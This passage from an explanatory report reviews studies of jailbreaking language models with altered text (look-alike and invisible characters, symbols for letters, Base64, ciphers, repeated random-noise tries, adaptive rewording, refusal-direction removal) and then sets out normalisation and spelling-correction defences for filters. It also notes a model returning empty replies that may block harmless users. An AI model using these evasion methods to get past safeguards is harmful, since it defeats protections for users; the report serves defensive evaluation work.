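Bin Safi also looked at how the models produce refusals. Earlier research had shown that refusal depends partly on a single direction in a model's internal values, and that removing this direction makes the model stop refusing. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the direction for normal Arabic ended all 17 refusals tested in romanised Arabic. Removing the direction for normal English ended only 12 of 41 refusals of text with digits in place of letters, which this model reads well. The samples are small, but the results suggest that refusing a familiar altered spelling can depend on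 a different mechanism from the one used for plain text.

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) covered more types of change. Five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters responded once to each version of 300 harmful requests. The table leaves out the small share of responses that the judge could not classify.

| Version | Harmful answer | Safe answer | Misunderstood |
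|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Look-alike characters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Symbols for letters | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

None of the text changes raised the overall rate of harmful answers. But Mistral 7B strongly affects this average because it gave harmful answers to 91 per cent of the plain requests. Across the other four models, the average rate was 5.8 per cent on plain text and barely changed with look-alikes, at 6.4 per cent. It fell to 0.9 per cent both with invisible characters and with symbols for letters.

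When symbols replaced letters, most of the apparent improvement in safety came from misunderstood requests. Of the 343 requests that had got a harmful answer in plain text, 242 now got an answer to a different question. For example, Mistral misread "573p-by-573p", meaning "step-by-step", as the dimensions of an image. A person checked 29 answers labelled as misunderstandings, from the harder versions, and confirmed 19, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

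Maddula's test of invisible characters was mild because it placed them before and after the request, leaving the words intact. The altered versions also contained emojis or extra wording, and Maddula sent no harmless requests for comparison. The results therefore do not show whether these models are safe against invisible characters inside words, or how often the models misunderstand ordinary users.

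### Repeated tries and newer models

These experiments tried each altered request only once. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested 159 harmful requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with repeated tries. The attack success rate rose from 0.6 per cent of requests, with one unaltered try each, to 78 per cent within 10,000 tries using random character noise.

A few small changes to a request can reveal failures that a single attempt misses. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), two GPT-4-series models refused in more than 94 per cent of 3,200 runs, but about a third of the requests got at least one answer that was not a full refusal. The changes tested preserved each request's meaning and included more than character edits.

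Newer models resist fixed transformations much better. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, on 7,826 harmful requests. Each request went through six fixed transformations, for 46,956 attempts per model. In other tests, an attacking language model either reworded the request once to make it more persuasive or tried many rewordings, using the target's replies to choose the next ones.

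| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed obfuscation | 0.17% of attempts | 0.04% of attempts |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% |

Fixed obfuscation produced 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5. Franco counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, labeled it harmful. The judges received only answers that an automatic scorer had flagged, so this check could remove false alarms but not find harmful answers the scorer had missed.

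The table exaggerates the gap between fixed obfuscation and adaptive search, because it counts each adaptive search as one attempt however many rewordings the search sends. Comparing the share of requests on which each method succeeded is fairer. If all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 were on different requests, fixed obfuscation succeeded on 1.0 per cent of requests, about an eighth of the rate for adaptive search. Against Fable 5, it succeeded on at most 0.2 per cent, still far below the 5 per cent for adaptive search.

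Franco's conclusion that obfuscation alone no longer works against leading models goes further than the tests support. The six transformations tested were Base64, character ciphers, splitting a request into pieces, adding example exchanges, role play, and presenting the request as an encyclopaedia article. Franco did not test look-alike or invisible characters, or thousands of random variants of one request. A low success rate on a few fixed versions is weak evidence that a model would resist someone who keeps trying new ones, for the reasons given in "Measuring whether a defence works".

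A low rate can also mean that a model is refusing to engage. In the persuasion and search tests, Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44 per cent of attempts, and Opus 4.8 to 9 per cent. When Franco counted only attempts that got a reply, adaptive search succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7 and 10.1 per cent. If Fable 5 also returned empty replies to encoded text, some of its strength there might come from blocking harmless users too. A test with only harmful requests cannot show whether this happens.

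Operators also cannot assume that a newer version will be as resistant. Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, did not go through the obfuscation test. A single persuasive rewording succeeded against it 7.63 per cent of the time, compared with 0.42 per cent for Fable 5, although Franco used different attacking models for the two versions.

### A ranking that changed with the judge

Obfuscation looks far more effective in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026). Niloy and Rahaman tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 50 prompts for each of five kinds of attack and one answer per prompt. The obfuscated prompts included symbols in place of letters, separated letters, encodings, ciphers and other languages. They succeeded 56 to 72 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and 62.3 per cent on average, compared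 with 7.7 per cent for direct requests.

But these rates include answers that the judge, a language model called Phi-4, labelled as only partly harmful. It labelled 7.1 per cent of the answers to obfuscated prompts, or about 25 out of 350, as fully harmful. Phi-4 was given only the first 500 characters of each answer, and it was one of the seven models tested, so it also graded its own answers. A preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

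Niloy and Rahaman also used a simple scoring rule that counted an answer as a success if it had at least 50 characters and contained no listed refusal phrase. The next table shows the results for all five kinds of attack combined, with 250 prompts per model.

| Model | Judge model, partly or fully harmful | Judge model, fully harmful | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
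| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable model under the simple rule, the second least vulnerable under the judge model's broad measure, and the least vulnerable when only fully harmful answers counted. The main cause was that the rule's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, while Llama-3.1-8B often wrote curly ones, which have a different code point. The rule therefore missed at least 49 refusals, just as a word list misses a word containing a look-alike letter, and counted them as successful attacks. Without those 49, the model's attack success rate under the rule would fall from 40.8 to about 21 per cent.

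The simple rule also counted many confused answers as successes if they were at least 50 characters long. This matters especially for obfuscation, because Bin Safi and Maddula found that small models often answer a different question when the text is altered.

The contrast with Franco's results could have several causes. The open models were much smaller, the obfuscated prompts were different, and a "partly harmful" rating from one judge is an easier standard to meet than agreement among four of five judges. Counting only fully harmful answers narrows the gap, but 7.1 per cent is still about 40 times the rate for Opus 4.8.

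### The cost to the quality of the answer

An attacker who gets past safety training may still receive a poor, and perhaps less harmful, answer because the model has to decode the text as well as solve the problem. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance five Claude models lost when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreak methods to harmless biology questions with known answers and compared the scores with those on the plain questions.

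Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1 per cent of its score on average, while Opus 4.6, with its thinking set to maximum, lost 7.7 per cent. This is partly because more capable models are better at decoding. In a check of three models' answers to one set of questions, each model answered most accurately under the methods it could decode.

The loss was also larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 12.0 per cent on the test that depended most on recall and 21.8 per cent on the one that depended most on reasoning. In a preliminary experiment with a longer task that required several actions, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training lost 40 per cent. Longer inputs also tended to cause larger losses, which agrees with Zhuo and colleagues' finding that noise does more damage in longer texts.

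These figures describe jailbreaks in general more than character-level changes. Nineteen of the 28 methods used ciphers or encodings, of which replacing letters with symbols was among the simplest, and the other nine used techniques such as role play. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, so the figures apply to an attacker who has found a good way to ask. Most of the methods do not get past the company's current filters. Zhu and colleagues also assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

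Altered text can still completely spoil a small model's answer. But an operator of a capable model should not rely on this effect for protection, especially when the request is mainly for facts.

### What each study tested

The studies' success rates can't be compared directly because the studies differ so much in the text changes they made, the models they tested and the number of attempts they allowed. No study in the table tried thousands of random respellings on a leading model from 2026.

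| Study | What it tested | Tries | What it therefore shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3; encodings, symbols for letters and other methods | One per request and method | Some 2023 models could read encoded requests that they had not learned to refuse; symbols for letters did little |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Inserted characters in harmless maths and programming problems | No harmful requests | Some models can read very noisy text; no evidence on refusals |
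| Bin Safi | Ten open models; digits for letters, and Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters | One per version | Small models lose refusals mostly to off-topic answers |
| Maddula | Five small open models; look-alikes, invisible characters, symbols for letters and Base64 | One per version | Misunderstanding can look like safety; no harmless comparison |
| Hughes and colleagues | Random character noise on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Up to 10,000 per request | Repeated noise could defeat a leading model of 2024 |
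| Franco | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5; six fixed transformations, without look-alikes or invisible characters | Six per request | Known encodings and framings rarely work on these two models |
| Niloy and Rahaman | Seven open models; mixed obfuscation and four other kinds of attack | One per prompt | Obfuscation gets at least partly harmful answers from small models, by a lenient and unvalidated judge |
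| Zhu and colleagues | Five Claude models; 28 jailbreak methods on harmless biology questions | Best of ten ways of asking | More capable models lose less accuracy; no evidence on how often the methods succeed |

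## Normalising text before it is screened

Bin Safi's models usually refused an altered request more often after they had restored its normal spelling. A simple program can do some of this restoring before a filter or model receives the text. It needs no training and adds almost no delay, but each of its rules also changes some harmless text.

Six steps cover most of the classes of change. For each step, the table shows an altered version of "funding" that the step repairs and an example of the damage the step can do.

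| Step | Repairs | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility normalisation (NFKC) | ｆｕｎｄｉｎｇ, in full-width letters | 2⁵ becomes 25 |
| Case folding | fUnDinG | "US" becomes "us" |
| Removing invisible characters | funding, with a zero-width space | Some Persian words change their meaning |
| Look-alike mapping | funding, with a Cyrillic letter | Russian "сор" (litter) becomes "cop" |
| Rejoining spaced letters | f u n d i n g | The quiz answers "b a d" become "bad" |
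| Reversing symbols for letters | fund1ng | "mp3" becomes "mpe" |

A program that lacks one of the steps usually misses the altered text which that step would repair. NFKC, for instance, turns full-width letters into ordinary ones but leaves the Cyrillic letter and the zero-width space unchanged. None of the six steps repairs "fundin" or "fudning", which need a spelling corrector (see "Correcting misspellings and training on altered text").

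The order of the steps matters when a sender combines changes. Suppose a message contains "f u n d 1 n g" in full-width characters. NFKC converts them to ordinary characters, rejoining gives "fund1ng", and replacing the "1" with "i" gives "funding". A program that replaced symbols before rejoining would treat the lone "1" as a number and leave it. The program also has to remove invisible characters before rejoining, because one among the spaces would break the pattern of single characters that the rejoining step looks for.

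### Compatibility normalisation and case folding

Unicode can often store the same text in more than one way. For example, "é" can be a single code point or a plain "e" followed by a separate accent. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) sets out standard forms that remove such differences. NFC joins letters and accents where it can, and NFD separates them. NFKC and NFKD do the same but also replace variants of ordinary letters and digits, such as full-width, circled and superscript ones, with the plain characters. The bold mathematical letters that Mistral-7B could not read in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' test are such variants, so NFKC would turn them into plain text.

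NFKC does not replace a Cyrillic "а" with the Latin letter, because Unicode does not treat one as a variant of the other. It also leaves zero-width spaces in place, because they have no ordinary counterpart. Unicode defines another operation, NFKC_Casefold, that applies NFKC, folds case and deletes invisible characters. A team should check which of the two its software library provides.

According to the Unicode Consortium's FAQ *Normalization*, NFC is the best form for general text, while NFKC loses information and suits narrower uses, such as usernames. The Consortium warns in particular about mathematical notation, where the style of a character can carry meaning. NFKC can also lengthen a text. In the worst case, an Arabic phrase stored as a single character becomes 18 characters. A filter that reads only a fixed number of characters may therefore cover less of a message after normalising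 it.

Case folding is simple in English, but not in every language. It turns the German "ß" into "ss", and UnicodeFYI's *Case Folding* lists Turkish as an exception, because the lowercase form of "I" in Turkish is a dotless "ı". Folding also discards the capitals that show the writer's opinion in spellings such as "repubLIEcans".

Case folding does little harm to a word list, since the operator can fold the list as well. It may do more harm to a classifier that learned from text with normal capitals. A team can avoid this by folding case only for the word list.

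### Why Unicode compares look-alikes instead of rewriting them

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Technical Standard 39, provides a way to tell whether two strings look the same. A program computes a "skeleton" for each string in four steps:

1. Separate accents from letters (NFD).
2. Delete invisible characters.
3. Replace each character with the representative of its group of look-alikes, using a published table.
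4. Apply NFD again.

If the text includes right-to-left scripts, the program first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen. Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are identical. Both "funding" with a Cyrillic letter and "funding" with a zero-width space have the skeleton "funding", so a filter that compares skeletons against its word list catches them.

The skeleton is often unreadable, because the table also replaces some ordinary letters and digits. It turns "m" into "rn", "1" into a lowercase "l" and "0" into an uppercase "O", since these look alike in some fonts, so "10 minutes" becomes "lO rninutes". This does no harm when comparing two strings, because both go through the same replacements. But a classifier that received skeletons would get unfamiliar tokens for every word containing an "m". The Unicode Consortium says that nobody should use the mappings to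 normalise identifiers, such as usernames and web addresses.

Comparing skeletons can go wrong too. "Modem" and "modern" have the same skeleton, so a list that contains one of them also catches the other. The chat server Ergo, which uses skeletons to stop people from imitating each other's nicknames, leaves out the "m" rule to reduce such false matches, according to paultendo's *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*. Skeletons also don't help with "fund1ng", which becomes "fundlng" rather than "funding".

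A classifier needs a different kind of table, which maps each look-alike to the ordinary letter and leaves ordinary letters alone. Many teams will build theirs from Unicode's confusables.txt, which maps about 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. paultendo's later *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt* used image comparison to find characters missing from that file, and nearly half of the 793 resembled "l", "i" or "j".

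The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* lists corrections and additions from a large backlog of public suggestions, so the table may now include some of those characters. Because the mappings can change with each version, an operator who stores the skeletons of a word list has to recompute them after every update. By contrast, text normalised to NFKC stays the same under later versions, provided all its characters were already in the standard when it was normalised.

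### When appearance and meaning disagree

NFKC and the look-alike table convert the 31 characters mentioned in paultendo's title differently. One of them is the long s, "ſ", which English printers once used for "s" but which looks like an "f". NFKC turns it into "s", while the look-alike table turns it into "f". In a quotation from an old book, "ſun" means "sun", so NFKC is right. But if someone writes "ſunding" in a message, the reader sees "funding", while a program that applies NFKC first gets "sunding".

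paultendo concludes that a developer who runs NFKC first should use a shorter table, of about 613 entries, that omits these conflicts and everything NFKC has already dealt with. This works well for usernames, where the developer wants to know whether "ſteve" is the same name as "steve". An evader, though, relies on what the reader sees. A filter should therefore compute skeletons from the raw text, even if it also makes an NFKC copy for its classifier.

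Replacing look-alike characters does the most damage to text in languages that normally use those characters. A program that maps every Cyrillic look-alike to a Latin letter will turn Russian text into a mixture of Cyrillic and Latin. It can avoid most of this damage by mapping only within words that mix Latin letters with Cyrillic or Greek ones. The Unicode standard's "moderately restrictive" level for identifiers also excludes these mixtures, although it allows Latin letters alongside any one other widely used script.

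Some harmless names fail even this test, such as "Toys-Я-Us" and "HλLF-LIFE", which the Unicode Consortium gives as examples of mixed scripts. The test also misses words written entirely in look-alikes, such as "scope" spelled with five Cyrillic letters. Flagging every word that could be a look-alike in another script would, according to the standard, catch a large number of legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings.

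The surrounding text is a better guide. The standard gives the example of "circle" spelled in Cyrillic letters, which is unremarkable in a Russian web address but suspicious before ".com". A filter can likewise treat a lone Cyrillic word in an English sentence as suspicious, although it will sometimes wrongly flag text from people who write in two languages.

A check for mixed scripts misses mathematical letters because Unicode counts them as common to all scripts, which is another reason to run NFKC as well.

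### Invisible characters that a language needs

Deleting every invisible character would have restored "funding" in the phishing emails that Microsoft found. It would also damage ordinary text in several languages. The Unicode Consortium gives three examples:

- **Persian.** One sequence of letters means "names of". With a zero-width non-joiner, a character that stops two letters from connecting, it means "a letter".
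- **Malayalam.** The word for "eyewitness" is incorrect without a non-joiner.
- **Sinhala.** The name "Sri Lanka" needs a zero-width joiner, which makes letters combine. Without it, the first part of the name takes a different and unacceptable shape.

The standard therefore recommends allowing these characters only where they have a function. A non-joiner, for example, may stand between two letters that would otherwise connect. Printed Latin letters don't connect, so a program that follows the rule can delete a non-joiner from "funding" and keep it in the Persian word. The check takes little time because joiners and non-joiners are rare.

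The Consortium wrote these rules for identifiers, and they are imperfect even there. Tamil needs a joining character in only one case, but the rules allow it in many others, where it usually makes no visible difference. The rules also do not cover emoji. The astronaut emoji can be made of a woman, a joiner and a rocket, and deleting the joiner leaves a woman next to a rocket. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales turn into a plain black flag if a program removes their invisible Tags characters. A program for general text needs exceptions for both kinds of emoji.

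An operator who only wants to search for words can more simply delete joiners from both the word list and the message, as the skeleton does. Persian words still match their own entries, but a few words that differ only by a non-joiner will falsely match each other.

### Spaced letters and symbols

To rejoin spaced letters, a program looks for a run of single characters with the same separator between them. Requiring a run of at least four leaves the quiz answers "b a d" alone, though the program will still join longer lists of answers into words or nonsense. The rule does not repair "fun ding", which contains no single letters, and deleting all spaces would again make "fun dinghy" contain "funding". If the sender spaces out two words evenly, as in "f u n d i n g n o w", the program also has to work out where one word ends and the next begins.

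Turning symbols back into letters involves guessing, since a "1" can stand for "i" or "l". The program can try both and keep whichever gives a known word. It should leave numbers, web addresses and email addresses unchanged. It also needs a list of exceptions for names that this rule misses, such as "mp3" or "H1N1".

### Six kinds of change on a Polish classifier

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested most of these steps together. Baszta is a small Polish classifier with 124 million parameters that labels text as hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime or self-harm. In an earlier test, it was only 41 per cent accurate on hateful sentences with added spaces, so they built a normaliser to run before it. The normaliser replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters, rejoins spaced letters, shortens runs of repeated letters and changes symbols back to the letters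 they stand for. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged.

They altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and ran each version through the classifier with and without the normaliser. Their main measure was macro F1. For one category, F1 is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of the classifier's flags that are correct and *R* is the share of true cases that it flags. Macro F1 is the average over the five categories, and 1 is a perfect score. On the unaltered prompts it was 0.496. The table also gives the share of verdicts that differ from those on the unaltered prompts, counting five verdicts per prompt.

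| Change | Macro F1, altered | Macro F1, normalised | Verdicts changed, altered | Verdicts changed, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Symbols for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several changes combined | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
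| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The normaliser removed the effect of look-alikes completely and most of the effect of added spaces and repeated letters. It did not restore missing accents, but the classifier still performed well without them. Restoring accents would require guessing. In Polish, for example, "sad" means "orchard" and "sąd" means "court", so the word "sad" alone doesn't show whether someone has removed an accent.

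When the prompts contained several changes at once, the normaliser recovered only about half of the lost macro F1. A sender loses nothing by combining changes as long as readers can still understand the text, so this result is probably closer than the average to what a determined evader would achieve.

The share of changed verdicts is a steadier measure here than macro F1. Macro F1 gives its five categories equal weight, but nearly all the prompts count as crime and very few as vulgarity, so a handful of vulgar prompts can noticeably change the score.

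Górski and colleagues point out that the test is partly circular, because they produced the altered prompts themselves and the normaliser reverses the same kinds of changes. The test therefore shows that the normaliser works on changes its designers had thought of. The classifier had also seen look-alikes, symbols in place of letters and missing accents in training, which may be why look-alikes and missing accents did so little damage even without the normaliser. A classifier without that training could do worse on altered prompts and benefit more from normalisation.

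All 520 prompts were harmful, so the test does not show how many harmless texts the normaliser would cause the classifier to flag. More false alarms would be a problem because the classifier already raises many. At the same setting, it flagged 10.9 per cent of the harmless texts in one Polish collection and 85.5 per cent in another, where many of the posts counted as harmless contained swearing.

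Unlike the changes in this test, random noise can scramble letters as well as alter their case or encoding. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied NFKC and case folding to randomly altered requests and merged repeated spaces, but no two variants became identical.

### Normalising the training data removes useful examples

Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DeBERTa-ConPara* that normalising training data can backfire, even when text is also normalised before screening and the aim is to train the classifier on the kind of text it will receive. They trained a detector of AI-written text partly on RAID, a public collection that contains each text in its original form and in versions with various changes.

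Normalisation turned many of the altered texts back into exact copies of the originals, and routine deduplication then removed these copies. This cut a sample of 1,892 texts to 1,223, a loss of 35.4 per cent. No examples of look-alike characters, zero-width spaces or altered spacing remained, so the detector never learned to deal with them.

Mady and colleagues trained one detector on raw text and one on normalised text, then tested each with and without normalising the test text, to separate the two uses of normalisation. The table shows how much AI-written text each detector caught at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human writing. The test covered 672,000 texts whose labels the researchers never saw.

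| Training data | Raw text at use | Normalised text at use |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Normalised | 79.5% | 94.5% |

Detection was worst when the detector was trained on normalised text but screened raw text. It caught 11 per cent of the AI-written texts with look-alike characters and 1 per cent of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these figures to 86 and 74 per cent. Adding normalisation before screening brought both to 97 per cent, the same as on unaltered text.

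Comparisons across a row are more reliable than those between rows because they use the same trained detector. Comparisons between rows involve separate training runs, and when Mady and colleagues repeated one setup three times from different random starting points, the results varied by more than ten points. The difference between 94.5 and 96.6 per cent could therefore be chance, but the losses on look-alikes and zero-width spaces are much too large for chance to explain.

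Normalisation at use helped against only those two of the collection's twelve kinds of change. It did nothing against paraphrase, for example. On other collections, which had no altered characters, it left the accuracy measures the same to four decimal places. This suggests that it does little harm to accuracy on ordinary English, but Mady and colleagues tested only English, and the normaliser deletes every invisible formatting character, including the joiners that Persian and Sinhala need.

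Existing filters can probably benefit without retraining. Look-alikes and zero-width spaces caused the same pattern of failure in Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that works quite differently and has no trained classifier. Detecting AI-written text is a different task from detecting spam or harmful requests, but normalising would remove the altered examples from any training set that pairs them with their originals. A team can avoid this by leaving the training data raw and normalising only incoming text.

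### Screening both copies

Normalisation creates a second copy of each message, and the operator has to decide which copy the filter screens and which one goes to the recipient or the answering model. For the filter, the best choice is usually both. Suppose that the service in the earlier example again receives 100 harmful messages with altered letters and 9,900 harmless ones. The results might look like this:

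| Copy screened | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw only | 40 | 198 |
| Normalised only | 80 | 230 |
| Both, with a flag on either | 84 | 250 |

Screening only the raw copy takes the least processing but misses most of the altered messages. Screening only the normalised copy catches more of them but removes evidence. For example, a classifier trained on raw spam may have learned to treat a zero-width space inside "funding" as a sign of spam in itself, and normalisation deletes that space. Normalisation can also distort text in other languages, so that the filter screens text the sender did not write.

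Screening both the raw and normalised copies catches 44 more harmful messages than screening the raw copy alone, but it also raises 52 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to a flagged message. If only the normalised copy is flagged, the operator can ask a person to check the message instead of blocking it.

Screening two copies takes up to twice as much computing, but the filter can skip the second if normalisation changed only capitals. Where a character has two plausible readings, such as "1" for "i" or "l", a team may want to screen a copy for each, but every extra copy raises the chance of flagging a harmless word as well as the chance of catching a disguised one.

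The recipient or answering model should normally get the original text, because normalising can change its meaning. For example, it can alter a Persian word or turn 2⁵ into 25.

Computer code is especially easy to damage. Merging repeated spaces can break a Python program, because Python uses indentation to mark its structure, and case folding can turn two variables into one. Programming languages also differ in how they treat Unicode variants. Python applies NFKC to the names in a program but not to all the text it handles, while Rust uses NFC because some mathematicians want two forms of the letter pi as separate names, as paultendo reports. A programmer may also ask a chatbot why a program won't run when the cause is a stray invisible character. If the chatbot receives the cleaned copy, it cannot find the cause because the cleaning has removed it.

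One advantage of passing on the normalised copy is that the model answers exactly the text the filter approved, so a sender can't exploit differences in how the two handle unusual characters. That may be worth the occasional damaged message for a bank's English-language help desk, which has little use for code, formulas or other scripts, but normalisation would damage too much of the text that a translation service or coding assistant needs.

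In either case, a team can find out which steps are worth keeping by switching them off one at a time and counting how many verdicts change on harmful and on harmless messages. The harmless sample should include the languages, emoji and code that its users send, because plain English alone would not reveal the errors that a step causes on them.

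## Correcting misspellings and training on altered text

No fixed rule can turn "fudning" back into "funding", because the correction depends on which word the writer meant. A developer can train a corrector to guess the word, give the classifier a coarser version of the text in which most misspellings disappear, or train the classifier on altered text. Each remedy works best on the changes its developer anticipated and can cause errors on ordinary text.

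### A corrector in front of the classifier

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) presents a word recogniser that rewrites a sentence before the classifier receives it. The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between, ignoring their order, so "funding" and "fudning" have the same representation. A small neural network then uses the whole sentence to pick the most likely word from a vocabulary of 10,000. The network was trained on film reviews in which a program had swapped, dropped, added or mistyped a letter inside each word.

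They tested the recogniser with a BERT-based classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Their attack tried every possible edit to the inner letters of the longer words until one reversed the label. In a small check, a human reader could still correctly identify the opinion in 48 of 50 reviews whose edits had fooled the classifier. The table shows the classifier's accuracy; guessing would score about 50 per cent.

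| Defence | Plain text | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random edits | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Training on successful attacks | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spelling corrector | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words left alone | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser with a larger second vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
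| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The last three rows differ in what happens to a word the recogniser can't identify. Consulting a second model with 78,000 words restored the text best, with 6.9 per cent of words wrong, compared with 10.6 per cent when every unknown word became "a". But using "a" protected the classifier better, because an attacker who can try every edit needs only one that works, and this method leaves fewer different inputs to try.

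The method also throws away correctly spelled words that are missing from the vocabulary. When Pruthi and colleagues used it to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning, accuracy on unaltered text fell from 89 to 84 per cent, because the recogniser had changed some names. *FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023) gives the example of a news item about the quiz-show host Alex Trebek, in which a similar recogniser replaced his first name, surname, the name of his show and the word "recovering" with a marker for unknown words.

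Nguyen and Chen's own corrector considers only words within one edit of what the sender typed, and uses the neighbouring words to choose among them. This lets it have a vocabulary of 100,000 words without choosing from all of them each time. They trained it on artificial errors and tested it on 53,154 text samples with real typos from the code-sharing site GitHub. About 51 per cent of its corrections were right, and it fixed 46 per cent of the errors. The version of Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser that leaves unknown words alone got 31 per cent of its corrections right and fixed 30 per cent of the errors.

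Even the better corrector made many wrong changes to human typing, which is a good reason to screen the original text as well. It also can't change "gr8" back to "great", because the two are more than one edit apart. No corrector can reliably detect an edit that produces another plausible word, such as "Tim" for "Tom".

### Typing errors inside Korean syllables

Correction is harder in Korean, where several keystrokes make up one visible character. Letters called jamo combine into syllable blocks such as 감, which consists of ㄱ, ㅏ and ㅁ. If a typist leaves out the ㅁ, 감기 ("a cold") becomes 가기 ("going"), which is also correctly spelled.

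Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, simulated five types of keyboard error in 35,030 four-option exam questions. These types covered 96 per cent of the errors in a large collection of real Korean typing and dictation mistakes. They tested each type at five strengths, altering between 5 and 25 per cent of the syllables or, for missing spaces, removing that share of the spaces. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five strengths.

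| Model | Plain | Neighbouring key | Final consonant dropped | Letter repeated | Letters reordered | Spaces dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 2.4B | 41.9% | 39.1% | 38.9% | 40.6% | 38.4% | 41.7% |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 47.2% | 43.7% | 43.3% | 45.3% | 41.4% | 46.9% |
| A.X 3.1 Light | 49.5% | 46.2% | 45.6% | 48.5% | 46.2% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.5% | 46.8% | 46.3% | 49.2% | 46.4% | 50.4% |

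At the highest strength, the largest loss was 10 percentage points. With reordered letters, the larger EXAONE model lost 5.8 points on average and the smaller one lost 3.5. This is partly because the larger model was more accurate to begin with, but it also lost a slightly bigger share of its accuracy above chance (26 per cent, compared with 21). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 235B, which are much larger, also lost accuracy.

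A Korean grammar corrector was little help. It lowered all four models' accuracy on questions with neighbouring-key errors, often missed errors that produced valid syllables, and turned some badly damaged questions into fluent ones with a different meaning. Warning the models about typos also made little difference. Asking them to reason step by step helped, but it also raised A.X Light's accuracy on questions without typos from 49.5 to 57.1 per cent, so much of the gain was unrelated to typos.

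Lee and Lee therefore propose using step-by-step reasoning only when a small classifier detects signs of typos in the model's internal values (see "Combining screens and limiting repeated attempts" for such probes). On questions with reordered letters, this raised the larger EXAONE model's accuracy from 41.4 to 44.7 per cent, recovering a little over half of what it had lost. Accuracy on plain questions did not fall for any model, and answers were on average 37 per cent shorter than when the models always reasoned. The detector also recognised types of error left out of its training, though it responded only weakly to missing spaces, which did little harm. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the study measured exam results, not refusals or filtering.

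### Representations that ignore small edits

Replacing unknown words with "a" worked because it turned many misspellings into the same input. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to the whole vocabulary. Its program sorts 100,000 common English words into clusters and replaces each word with the most frequent word in its cluster before passing the text to the classifier.

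Two words are linked if the same typo could come from either. Removing one letter turns both "funding" and "finding" into "fnding", for example. The simplest version puts all linked words in one cluster, so a spam filter built this way could not tell "funding" from "finding". A second version separates some linked words again, aiming for the highest value of

γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

Fidelity is higher when frequent words have their own clusters, and stability is higher when all the typos of a word fall into the same cluster. Jones and colleagues set the weight γ, which lies between 0 and 1, to 0.3. If a typo could come from words in different clusters, it goes to the cluster of the more frequent word.

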